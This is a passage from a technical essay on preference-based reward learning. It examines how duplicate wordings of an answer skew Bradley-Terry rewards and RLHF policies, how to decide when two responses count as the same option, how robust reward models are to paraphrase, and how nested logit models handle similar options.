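By the identity above, the KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a preference for text that the base model finds likely. Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights. They want to counter the way tuning amplifies majorities: at β = 10, a response that 80% of people prefer to its only rival ends up with 99.9999% of the probability if both start out equal. Their best policy has the form

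π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ · exp(βr(y))

where 1/β is now the weight on entropy, and γ is the weight on the base model divided by the weight on entropy. An ordinary KL penalty has γ = 1.

Suppose an answer has base probability b, divided evenly among n wordings with equal rewards. Apart from the reward factor, its total weight is

n · (b/n)^γ = n^(1−γ) · b^γ

The number of wordings affects how likely the policy is to give an answer unless γ = 1. Extra wordings make an answer more likely when γ is below 1 and less likely when it is above 1. The table compares an answer that has nine wordings with an answer that has one, when both have equal rewards and the same total base probability.

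| γ | Nine-wording answer's share |
|---|---|
| 0 (entropy bonus alone) | 90% |
| 1/2 | 75% |
| 1 (ordinary KL penalty) | 50% |
| 2 | 10% |

Slocum and colleagues use γ = 1/2 to generate more varied short stories about a doctor, whom the ordinary model repeatedly named Amelia. This value of γ makes rare names more likely, but it also favours plots that the model can phrase in many ways.

An exponent above 1 can come from the annotators. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer text that sounds familiar, and model this by adding a multiple of log π_base(y) to the reward. This raises the best policy's exponent, γ, above 1. To test for the bias, they took 6,874 response pairs with equal correctness ratings and looked at which response was rated more helpful. They estimated the weight on log-probability at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

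These estimates don't measure how much an answer loses by having many wordings. They use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the policy formula uses the probability of the whole response. More importantly, a sentence with nine equally natural paraphrases can have a low probability as a string and still sound familiar, so annotators who like familiar text would have no reason to mark it down.

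Sampling settings can change the exponent too. Raising every response's probability to a power above 1 and rescaling makes likely strings more likely, which lowers the probability of answers that are split across many wordings. In the limit, the model always produces its most likely string, so in the opening example it would always write the weaver sentence. The usual temperature setting rescales one token at a time, so it only approximates rescaling whole responses.

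### When a method matches preferences response by response

Some methods aim to reflect how people are divided instead of giving everybody the majority's favourite. In inclusive learning, the log of the policy's own probability serves as the reward. The predicted chance that people choose x over y is therefore

π(x) / (π(x) + π(y))

and training fits these predictions to the observed choices, with a KL penalty towards the base model. Slocum and colleagues' method has the same target if the entropy weight is 1 and the base model gets no weight.

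Xu and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong even with pairwise comparisons. In their dichotomy model, where each person likes all messages of one type equally, suppose 60% prefer type A and 40% prefer type B. There are ten messages of type A and n of type B, and the policy gives all messages of one type the same probability. To match the choices, each A message must be 1.5 times as likely as each B message. The total for type A is then

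(10 · 1.5) / (10 · 1.5 + n) = 15 / (15 + n)

With n = 10, this is 15/25, or 60%, as intended. With n = 100, it is 15/115, or 13%. The policy still predicts every comparison between an A message and a B message correctly, but it mostly produces the messages that the minority prefers.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the base model produces type A 80% of the time. Dropping type A gives a KL divergence of only log(1/0.2), or about 1.6. Keeping type A's total probability fixed means mispredicting the comparisons, and the resulting loss grows without limit as n increases. Xu and colleagues prove that type A's probability goes to zero for large n, provided the data contain enough choices of both types.

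Direct Preference Optimization, by contrast, compares each response's probability with its base probability. With the same pairwise data, the same 80% base share and β = 1, it gives type A a weight of 0.8 · 1.5 and type B a weight of 0.2. Type A therefore gets 86% for any number of wordings n, although this doesn't reproduce the 60/40 split.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) fails in a similar way. For each comparison, its loss is zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by a chosen margin δ, and otherwise equals the shortfall. With a 60/40 split and plenty of data, the loss is lowest when each A message is e^δ times as likely as each B message. Any majority short of unanimity gives the same ratio. At δ = 1, type A gets 73% of the probability when n = 10 and 21% when n = 100.

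Xu and colleagues argue that both methods would favour long answers. Suppose one idea takes about ten words to express and another about a thousand, and 60% of people prefer the short one. There are probably far more ways to word the long one, so a policy that matches preferences string by string would mostly express that idea. This bias would arise even if annotators didn't care about length.

The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Xu and colleagues' evidence for these two methods comes from proofs and simulations in which all messages of a type are equally likely. Real wordings vary greatly in probability, and annotators see only a tiny fraction of them, so the outcome depends on how a network generalizes to wordings that never appeared in a comparison.

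### The base model's spread over wordings counts twice

The base model affects an ordinary RLHF policy in two ways. It usually generates the responses that annotators compare, which affects the fitted reward, and it is the reference in the KL penalty.

The earlier example with options a, b and c can separate the two effects. In it, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time and c beats a 55% of the time. Suppose c has two wordings, a and b have one each, and the base model gives each of these four strings a probability of 25%. A developer could draw comparisons from the base model, so that c makes up half the draws, or draw the three answers equally often. The reference could likewise be the base model or a distribution that gives each answer a probability of one third. The table shows the resulting policy at β = 10.

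| Comparisons | Reference | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal by answer | Equal by answer | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Equal by answer | Base model | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| From base model | Equal by answer | 25% | 68% | 7% |
| From base model | Base model | 24% | 64% | 13% |

As before, the way the developer draws comparisons determines whether a or b has the largest share. The reference roughly doubles c's share but barely changes a's share relative to b's. Removing duplicates from the comparison data therefore solves only part of the problem. It moves the developer from the last row to the second, where the reference still raises c's share.

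The result in the last row depends on the total probability the base model gives c, which is 50%. If a thousand wordings of c shared that 50% and annotators valued them all equally, c would appear in the comparisons just as often and have the same total probability under the reference, so the policy would not change. Splitting an answer into exact clones therefore doesn't affect ordinary RLHF when both steps use the base model's probabilities. The policy still depends on the answer's total base probability, which comes from the base model's training and not from the annotators.

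### Counting answers instead of strings

The same distinction matters when researchers measure whether tuning has made a model less varied. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) counts the effective number of different correct solutions as exp(H), where H is the entropy over meanings among correct responses. Suppose a policy produces nine river sentences and one weaver sentence, each 10% of the time. If every string counts separately, the effective number of responses is ten, and an entropy bonus over strings would score the policy as perfectly diverse. Grouping the strings by meaning gives shares of 90% and 10%, and an effective number of about 1.4.

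Inclusive learning could also work with answers instead of individual wordings. If π(x) in its formula stood for the total probability of everything that means the same as x, a 60/40 split in the comparisons would give type A 60% of the policy for any n. This total is hard to compute because nobody can list every wording of an answer. A developer would have to sample responses, group them by meaning and estimate each group's share, then repeat the process as the policy changes during training.

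*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) defines this kind of grouping as a function that assigns each piece of text one meaning from a fixed list, with an extra category for text that expresses none of them. If the list for the time prompt contained only rivers and weavers, a sculptor sentence would go in the extra category, along with blank replies and refusals.

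## When two options should count as one

Every remedy for duplicates, including counting answers instead of strings, requires somebody to decide which strings give the same answer. If a developer splits options too finely, the number of wordings affects the result. If they merge options too coarsely, answers that people have good reason to tell apart get the same reward.

Suppose somebody asks whether it is safe to eat cooked rice that has sat out overnight. A rule for counting options has to deal with pairs of replies like these:

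- One reply warns that the rice could make them ill, and the other that it could make them sick.
- One reply says that the rice is safe to eat, and the other that it is not safe to eat.
- Both replies advise throwing the rice away. One gives a sound reason, that reheating doesn't destroy the toxins some bacteria produce. The other claims that rice becomes poisonous when it dries out.
- Both replies give the same advice for the same reason, but one is kind and the other is curt.
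- Both replies suggest frying a fresh batch, one with soy sauce and the other with gluten-free tamari. Most people would be equally happy with either, but soy sauce usually contains wheat, which people with coeliac disease can't eat.

A developer could count two replies as one option if their text is identical, if every annotator values them equally, if their embeddings are close, or if no difference between them could justify a preference. The last rule comes from the philosopher John Broome. The table shows how many options each pair contains under each rule.

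| Difference | Identical text | Equal value to every annotator | Close embeddings | No difference that could justify a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | two | one, if nobody minds which | one | one |
| Added "not" | two | two | possibly one | two |
| Sound or faulty reason | two | two, if an annotator notices | probably one | two |
| Kind or curt | two | two, if any annotator cares | depends on the embedding | two, if tone matters |
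| Soy sauce or tamari | two | two, if the minority is represented | probably one | two |

### Identical text and equal value

Comparing strings takes little compute and never merges two replies that a reader could tell apart. But it counts two replies as different even if they differ only by a comma or by "ill" in place of "sick", so it removes exact repeats and leaves all the paraphrases.

Two options are exact clones if every annotator values them equally. This definition suits reward learning because a reward represents only value, but it ignores meaning. A river metaphor and a sculptor metaphor are exact clones if everybody finds them equally good, and so are two different wrong answers that everybody considers worthless. Ignoring meaning is a problem only if the developer wants varied answers as well as accurate rewards.

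Equal value is also hard to verify. Suppose half the annotators prefer kind replies to curt ones, and the other half prefer curt replies. Each style wins half the comparisons between them, just as it would if nobody cared about tone. Adding a neutral reply that everybody ranks in the middle doesn't help, because it also wins half its comparisons with each style. To detect the disagreement, the developer would have to ask the same people about several pairs. Those who chose the kind reply over the neutral one would also choose the neutral reply over the curt one.

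The result also depends on who the annotators are. If 1% of users have coeliac disease and a developer recruits 40 annotators at random, there is a 67% chance that none of them has it. Soy sauce and tamari would then look like exact clones. The replies with sound and faulty reasons also have equal value if no annotator knows enough about food safety to spot the mistake.

### Closeness depends on what one compares

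Embeddings make it possible to compare replies without asking anybody, provided that similar texts have similar rewards. Procaccia and colleagues state this assumption as an inequality. For every annotator i and some fixed number K,

|rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y)| ≤ K · distance(x, y)

where rᵢ is that annotator's reward.

The added "not" is a problem for this assumption. The two replies share a topic and differ by only one word, so an embedding could easily place them close together. Suppose their distance is 0.1 and an annotator's rewards for them differ by 5. K must then be at least 50, so the assumption also allows the rewards for any other two replies at a distance of 0.1 to differ by 5, even if those replies are harmless paraphrases of each other. The inequality still holds, but it puts almost no useful limit on how much replies at that distance can differ in value.

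Similarity cutoffs have the same weakness. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on altered texts, and required some alterations to have a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. One of those alterations deletes a random word, which could be "not". They acknowledge that such changes don't always preserve meaning. A stricter cutoff wouldn't necessarily help, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same request often have a similarity above 0.8 even when they express different ideas.

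Responses are similar only in particular respects. Among a gloomy sentence about a river, a cheerful one about a river and a gloomy one about a weaver, the first two are the most alike in imagery, but the first and third are the most alike in mood. An embedding combines imagery and mood into a single distance, so choosing an embedding also means choosing how much each matters. Halpern and colleagues make this point about methods that use distances to discount near-duplicates. These methods reduce the need to find duplicates, but the developer still has to specify when two responses count as close.

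Which differences matter also depends on the request. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on sets of four responses that differ in style, with prompts written to suit each one. In one set, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Whether the two should count as one option can't depend on their text alone, since somebody who just wants to know what the term means might be happy with either. Four reward models averaged between 65% and 70% on the benchmark.

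Closeness also doesn't divide replies into groups. If the cutoff is a distance of 0.1 and three replies lie on a line at 0, 0.08 and 0.16, the middle reply is close to both of the others, but they aren't close to each other. Merging all three combines two replies that are more than 0.1 apart, and any other grouping separates two that are within 0.1. With thousands of paraphrases, merging every close pair could combine a kind reply with a curt one through a chain of small differences.

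### Differences that could justify a preference

Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) deals with the same question about the outcomes of a decision. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) and *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discuss Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he would rather go mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly.

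These preferences form a cycle, which decision theorists normally consider irrational. The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes. Maurice likes staying at home after turning down Rome best, and likes staying at home after turning down the mountains least.

But splitting an option according to what it is compared with removes any cycle. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb who wants only a high return, but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, even Herb is consistent. Broome worried that the rule against cycles would then be empty, because nobody could break it.

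Something similar happens in reward learning. In the earlier example with options a, b and c, the majorities form a cycle, so no three rewards fit all of the win rates. If we instead count "a when compared with b" and "a when compared with c" as different options, and split b and c in the same way, there are six options, each with a single opponent. The Bradley-Terry model then fits every win rate exactly, but it no longer ranks a, b and c or predicts any new comparison.

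Broome therefore limits the splitting by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Broome also gives a second version, which lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent unless some difference justifies a preference. Filipović notes that Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition. They have different effects on a reward learner, because the first merges duplicates while the second only gives them equal rewards, so the number of duplicates can still affect other options.

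Broome's rule gives sensible answers for the replies about rice. The difference between "ill" and "sick" doesn't justify a preference, but a "not" that reverses the advice does. A faulty reason also justifies one, even if no annotator notices it, because a reader who believes that only dry rice is dangerous might eat moist rice that isn't safe. Broome's rule concerns one person's preferences, so the soy sauce case requires extending it to a group. The natural extension is to count two replies as different if anybody has a good reason to prefer one.

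The main objection is that someone still has to define a good reason. In Filipović's version of the example, if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. Whether this makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether it is rational to care about feeling silly, and the rule was supposed to settle that kind of question. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to explain why Herb's dislike of Fiat shares when Volkswagen is on offer doesn't. Filipović concludes that any outside limit on splitting needs a further theory of what people may reasonably care about.

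Mamou would leave this to the person making the decision. On his view, decision theory assumes that the description of the options already includes everything relevant to that person, and doesn't cover whether the description is legitimate. Filipović replies that this is too permissive, because Herb can say that the alternative is relevant to him. The same problem would arise with annotators. If one annotator's dislike of the word "sick" is enough to split one option into two, almost every paraphrase becomes a separate option, and the number of paraphrases matters again.

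Nobody can apply Broome's rule without first deciding which differences matter. A developer could write that decision into the instructions for annotators, for example by saying that tone matters and the choice between synonyms doesn't. This would make explicit a value judgement that a similarity cutoff of 0.7 leaves implicit.

### The cost of merging too much

When options are split too finely, a single extra wording of c can put b above a, as in the earlier examples. Merging options too coarsely causes a different harm, often to a minority.

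Suppose 90% of people can't tell soy sauce from tamari, and the other 10% can't eat soy sauce. The three possible replies are to season the rice with soy sauce, tamari or salt.

| Comparison | 90% of people | 10% of people | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamari over soy sauce | 50% | 100% | 55% |
| Tamari over salt | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Soy sauce over salt | 60% | 0% | 54% |

If the developer treats these as three options and draws them equally often, the fitted reward for tamari is about 0.22 higher than for soy sauce. If the base model suggests soy sauce nine times as often as tamari, tuning at β = 10 then raises tamari's share of the two from 10% to about 49%. If the developer instead merges soy sauce and tamari, both get the same reward and tamari's share stays at 10%. Most people who can't eat soy sauce would then keep getting a suggestion they can't use, even though the majority would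 lose nothing if the model suggested tamari instead.

A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by deciding separately how much weight two options get and whether they share a reward. Soy sauce and tamari could together get the weight of one option when the developer chooses or weights comparisons, but keep separate rewards. Wrongly judging whether they are the same would then change how much the two replies influence the other rewards, but the learner could still learn the difference between them.

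### Whether frequency should count

Duplicates arguably should count sometimes, because how often an option appears can be informative. If 60 out of 100 people who write their own metaphor for time choose a river, that is some evidence that people like the image. If thousands of users ask the same question in slightly different words, it makes sense to care more about answering it well.

The second case is a reason to give common questions more weight, but developers can't use it to decide how many wordings of one answer to include among the responses to a question. Similarly, merging options doesn't reduce the number of annotators who compared them, even if those annotators all agree.

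The first case is stronger, but it assumes that people wrote the duplicates independently. In RLHF, a language model usually writes them, and a developer can double the number of river sentences by drawing more samples from a model that often writes about rivers. An answer may also have many variants just because English has many ways to phrase it.

Even when frequency is good evidence that people like an answer, the standard reward learner uses it incorrectly. In the earlier example, adding four copies of a moved c to the top of the ranking, which is the opposite of what should happen if the copies had meant that people liked a. Frequency also already affects the policy through the KL penalty.

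A better approach is to merge the duplicates, record how many there were, and decide separately how much that number should matter. Merging also keeps the precision gained from repeated comparisons. If ten river sentences are each compared with the weaver sentence 100 times, the pooled win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, versus 5 points for each sentence separately.

### Whether reward models score paraphrases alike

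A neural network takes the text of each reply as input, so it might learn to give paraphrases similar scores without anyone deciding which replies are the same. Several tests have found that publicly available reward models often score paraphrases differently.

Wu and colleagues tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark in which the model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. They used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase the prompt and both responses while keeping the meaning and style. In at least seven of the ten models, accuracy fell by between 8 and 16 percentage points. One Skywork model's accuracy fell from 91% to 75%, so it changed its ranking of at least 16% of the pairs. Deleting a random word from the prompt and from each response lowered no model's accuracy by more than about 4 points.

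Wu and colleagues looked mainly at rankings because requiring equal scores would be too strict a test. Putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, which could justify a lower score. If both responses change in the same way, the better one should still rank higher. The paraphrases were not guaranteed to keep the original meaning, though the team found them reasonable in small manual checks.

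*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a worst-case search for rewording that reverses a reward model's ranking. The search starts with pairs that the model ranks correctly and finds the five tokens in each response that most affect the reward. GPT-4o then rewrites the text at those points, with instructions to preserve the meaning. This repeats until the ranking reverses, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how often the ranking reversed on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

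| Reward model | Correct before rewriting | Correct rankings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 53% | 53% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 41% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 64% | 38% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 74% | 31% |

On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the search reversed between 28% and 64% of correct rankings.

These figures measure how often a search can find a paraphrase that changes the ranking, not how often an ordinary paraphrase changes it. The more accurate models in the table had fewer reversals. Beaver-7B was barely better than chance to begin with, so many of its correct rankings may have been near-ties that a small change could reverse.

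Some rewrites also changed more than the wording. In one published example, a reply to somebody who enjoys getting drunk begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and the rewrite begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The rewrite is more flippant, so it may deserve a lower score, but ranking it below a reply that simply approves of the drinking is probably a mistake.

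An option in reward learning usually includes the prompt, so rewording the request creates new options too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested the effect of rewording with 2,390 recordings of robots and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. Each reward model watched a recording and scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5. A contradiction meant that the same recording got a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another.

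As the reward model, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory verdicts on 15% of recordings when the paraphrases replaced individual words, and on 30% when they switched between describing an action and describing its end state. For two models trained to score robots, the rates ranged from 3% to 11% across all types of paraphrase. Each recording had about nine paraphrases, so a single one was less likely to change the verdict. GPT-5.1's verdict differed from its verdict on the original instruction for 4% to 10% of paraphrases.

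This benchmark has the most careful check of sameness. Three language models checked every paraphrase, and Jeung and colleagues discarded it if any model flagged a difference in meaning, even an added "slowly". In a sample of 210, this removed 24 of the 25 paraphrases that at least one of two human annotators had flagged, along with 17 that neither had flagged. Discarding too many paraphrases is the right error for a benchmark, because losing a good paraphrase does little harm, while keeping one that differs in meaning would make a correct reward model look inconsistent. The same error does more harm when a developer is removing duplicates from training data, because every paraphrase that the check wrongly rejects as a duplicate stays in the data as an extra option.

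Inconsistent scores also lead to worse choices. When used as reward models to pick the best of 20 recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average scoring error, but Gemini gave contradictory scores for 61% of recordings and Claude for 16%. Gemini's picks had an average true score of 3.2, hardly better than a random choice, while Claude's averaged 4.0.

Training can make scores more consistent across paraphrases. Wu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score. This reduced the accuracy lost to paraphrasing from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety questions. But it made almost no difference on harder chat questions, slightly increased the drop from paraphrasing on reasoning questions, and lowered accuracy on the original texts by about 2 to 6 points. One possible reason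 is that some paraphrases differed in quality from the originals, so the penalty trained the model to ignore differences that mattered.

Jeung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with a similar penalty, and its contradictions under the hardest paraphrases fell from 20% to 6%. Part of the drop probably came from the progress labels also used in training, since one of the specialised models reached 9% without the penalty.

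## Nested logit and other models of similar options

Since the 1970s, economists have addressed the red bus/blue bus problem with models, such as nested logit, that allow the noise in people's impressions of similar options to be correlated. These models can give the two buses together about the same share that one bus had alone. They work well for choices from longer lists but help much less when annotators compare two responses at a time.

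### Noise that similar options share

The best-known model of this kind is nested logit, which *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) traces to McFadden and to Ben-Akiva's thesis, *Structure of passenger travel demand models* (1973). The modeller first sorts the options into groups called nests, with each option in exactly one nest. For example, "cat" and "feline" could form one nest and "dog" another. Each impression then has three parts:

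impression of y = r(y) + (noise shared by everything in y's nest) + λ · (y's own noise)

Each option's own noise is an independent Gumbel draw. The nest's dissimilarity parameter, λ, lies between 0 and 1. The shared noise is distributed so that each option's total noise is also a standard Gumbel draw, which makes the correlation between the noise of two options in the same nest 1 − λ².

At λ = 1, options in a nest share no noise, and the model is standard logit. As λ falls towards zero, almost all the noise is shared, so people who like one option in a nest like the others too. Nested logit belongs to a larger family called generalized extreme value models. *GEV* (Train, 2009) describes standard logit as the member of this family in which all the correlations are zero.

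The choice probabilities follow in two steps. Within a nest, the shared noise is the same for every option, so it can't affect which of them wins. Only each option's own noise matters, and shrinking that noise by a factor of λ has the same effect as dividing the rewards by λ:

P(x chosen, given that its nest is chosen) = exp(r(x)/λ) / W

Here W is the sum of exp(r(y)/λ) over all the options in the nest that are on the list.

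Next, the nests compete with each other. When several options have Gumbel noise of the same size, the impression of the best one also has Gumbel noise, centred on λ · log W. Adding the shared noise brings the total back to a standard Gumbel draw. The nests therefore compete in an ordinary logit model, with λ · log W as the reward of the whole nest:

P(nest chosen) = W^λ / (sum of the same expression over all nests, each with its own W and λ)

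The probability of an option is the product of these two probabilities. Pham and Mai (2026), in *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models*, describe this as a two-stage choice, first of a nest and then of an option inside it, and call log W the nest's inclusive value. But the formula follows from the correlated noise even if people look at all the options at once.

If a nest contains n options with the same reward r, the nest's total reward is r + λ · log(n). Duplicates therefore still give the nest a bonus of λ · log(n), which equals log(n) in ordinary logit (λ = 1) and shrinks to zero as λ approaches zero.

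### Dogs, cats and felines

In the earlier example, people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, and the list offers "dog", "cat" and "feline". With equal rewards, nested logit gives

P(dog) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

The table also shows what happens if there are ten words for cats.

| λ | P(dog) with two words for cats | P(dog) with ten words for cats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 33% | 9% |
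| 0.5 | 41% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 44% |
| approaching 0 | 50% | 50% |

A moderate λ is a reasonable approximation with one duplicate, but ten duplicates still take about half of the dog's share. Language models produce many paraphrases, so λ would have to be very close to zero for the approximation to hold.

Nested logit keeps part of Luce's IIA. As *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains, the ratio of the choice probabilities of two options in the same nest doesn't depend on any other option, while the ratio for options in different nests depends on all the options in those two nests and no others. If "dog" and "goldfish" each have their own nest, adding "feline" to the nest containing "cat" changes the ratio of "cat" to "dog" but not the ratio of "dog" to "goldfish".

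A very small λ also makes choices within a nest very sensitive to differences in reward. Suppose the reward for "cat" is 0.1 higher than the reward for "feline". People then choose "cat" over "feline" 52% of the time at λ = 1, 73% at λ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at λ = 0.01. A small λ suits a sentence and a misspelled copy of it, since nearly everybody prefers the correctly spelled version. But if people choose between two paraphrases almost at random, a small λ can fit their choices only if the paraphrases have almost identical rewards.

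### Refitting the choices that reversed the reward

In the example from Xu and colleagues with two messages of type A and one of type B, the shares were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the logit model gave the less popular type B the higher reward. Suppose we put the two A messages in one nest. To match their combined share of 0.6, we need

2^λ · exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6/0.4

which gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(1.5) − λ · ln(2)

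The gap has the right sign only if λ is below ln(1.5)/ln(2), or about 0.585. In the experiment with three GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response, where 70% of the simulated annotators preferred GPT-4's style, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) − λ · ln(3), so λ has to be below about 0.77.

| λ | Reward of A minus B | Reward of GPT-4 minus GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
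| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| approaching 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

So nested logit can correct the reversal, but grouping the right options together isn't enough. With λ = 0.7, the popular type still gets the lower reward even though the two A messages are in the same nest.

We can't tell from the choice shares alone which row of the table is right, because every value of λ reproduces the shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 exactly, each with a different gap between the rewards. A developer who always shows two A messages and one B message could collect a million choices without learning which type people prefer.

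### What changes when people compare two responses

Now suppose the list contains just two options, x and y, from different nests. Each nest then has a single option on the list, so W for the first nest is exp(r(x)/λ). Raising this to the power λ gives

(exp(r(x)/λ))^λ = exp(r(x))

The λ cancels. The same happens for y, even if its nest has a different λ, and the probability of choosing x is

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

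In a comparison between two options from different nests, each nest's λ cancels and nested logit reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. It therefore makes the same prediction and has the same loss as an ordinary reward model. Pham and Mai use the same cancellation when they fix λ at 1 for any nest that has only one member.

This cancellation depends on dividing the rewards by λ within each nest. Some versions of nested logit leave the division out, and Heiss (2002), in *Structural choice analysis with nested logit models*, warns of confusion about how to write the model's choice probabilities. In the versions without the division, an option alone in its nest enters the choice between nests with a reward of λ · r(x). Adding the same constant to every reward then changes the predicted choices if two nests have different values of λ.

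Because of the cancellation, nested logit doesn't solve the main problem with pairwise comparisons. In the earlier example, a majority prefers a to b, but adding a copy of c reverses their rewards. Suppose c and its copy share a nest, and a and b each have their own. Every comparison that involves a or b then has the same loss as under Bradley-Terry. People choose between c and its copy at random, which equal rewards fit perfectly for any λ. The best-fitting rewards are therefore the same as under Bradley-Terry, and b still gets a higher reward than a. As Halpern and colleagues show for Bradley-Terry, these rewards follow the Borda score, which counts each copy of c separately.

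Nested logit does help if the damage comes from comparisons between the copies. In another earlier example, 60% of people preferred a to b, and everybody preferred b to a slightly worse copy, b′. Bradley-Terry put b ahead of a because it could fit b's easy wins over b′ only by raising b's reward. In nested logit, if b and b′ share a nest with a very small λ, a tiny difference in reward is enough for b to beat b′ almost every time. The rewards of b and b′ can then be nearly equal, and a stays ahead of both by ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

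### Where λ and the nests come from

To estimate λ from longer lists, a developer has to vary how many members of a nest appear. On a list with k equally good messages of type A and one of type B, the logarithm of the odds of choosing type A is

r(A) − r(B) + λ · ln(k)

Here the slope λ is how quickly the odds rise as copies are added. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the simulated annotators chose GPT-4 about 70% of the time whether the list had one GPT-4 response or three. Fitting the two training sets together would therefore have given a λ close to zero and the correct reward gap, which fitting only the set with three GPT-4 responses couldn't have done.

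Pairwise comparisons can also provide information about λ, but only if the options in a nest differ in reward. Suppose one river sentence beats a weaver sentence 60% of the time, and another river sentence ties with the weaver sentence. Bradley-Terry predicts that the better river sentence will beat the worse one 60% of the time. If it wins 69% of the time instead, λ is about 0.5, because halving the noise doubles the effect of the same difference in reward. Exact clones have the same reward, so each would win half the time whatever the value of λ.

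When all the options in a list come from a single nest, they share one dissimilarity parameter, λ. The econometrics textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* shows that the choices then follow an ordinary logit model with every coefficient divided by λ. Small rewards with a small λ can therefore produce the same choice probabilities as large rewards with a large λ, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the choices.

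Even with suitable data, fitting can miss the best solution. According to *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, one can estimate the choices within nests, compute the inclusive values and then estimate the choices between nests, but fitting everything together uses the data more efficiently. If λ is fixed and rewards are linear in known features, the best rewards are straightforward to find because every local optimum is the best fit overall. This is not guaranteed when λ also has to be learned. Pham and Mai tested common fitting methods on eight real datasets and found that some stopped normally at an inferior solution. In the hardest case, the best result from three methods with five starts each was still 4.3% below the best achievable fit.

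The proposed method has a guarantee, but its worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of different λ values. For a language model, every prompt could need its own nests, so a developer would probably have to use one λ for all the nests. The guarantee also doesn't cover the neural networks that compute rewards in practice.

The developer also has to decide which options belong in the same nest. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that finding the nests from choice data takes a number of statistical tests that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. This might be feasible for a few dozen products that millions of people buy, but most responses a reward model scores are new. In practice, the developer would have to group responses by meaning, which raises the earlier difficulties about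 when two responses count as the same.

Nests that look sensible may also describe people's choices badly. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) compares a nested logit model, which uses explicitly defined groups of school programmes, with a model that learns similarities from the choices. The second model predicted families' rankings better. When a family's first choice was a special education programme, nested logit should have made other such programmes much more likely to be the second choice, but it barely changed their probabilities. Few families chose these programmes first, so separating them from the rest would have improved the model's fit to the data only slightly.

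Putting responses into a nest also doesn't help if the developer has already merged them and lost track of what each merged option contained. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) makes this point about the "outside option" in economics, which combines everything a shopper could choose that isn't listed. If "the river answer" means ten polished sentences on one list and a single clumsy one on another, it has no single reward for a nested logit to learn.

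No published study appears to have fitted a nested logit to the rewards of a language model. Xu and colleagues left designing better algorithms to future work. The step is small in principle, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward already means estimating a logit model with two alternatives. But there has been little reason to try it, because most published work uses pairs, where nested logit would change only the comparisons within a nest.

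### Similarity without fixed nests

A response that offers both a river and a weaver metaphor doesn't fit in a single nest. Several other models don't require each option to belong to exactly one nest.

**Correlated probit** replaces Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise and allows a separate correlation for every pair of options. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have the same average value and only the last two are correlated, "dog" gets 33% of the choices when that correlation is 0, 42% when it is 0.75, and 50% as it approaches 1. Nested logit gives "dog" 41% at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, so the shape of the noise makes little difference here.

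The flexibility requires many more parameters. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues count n(n+3)/2 for n options, which is 5,150 for 100 options, while logit needs only 100. The choice probabilities also have no simple formula when the list of options is long, so researchers usually approximate them by simulation.

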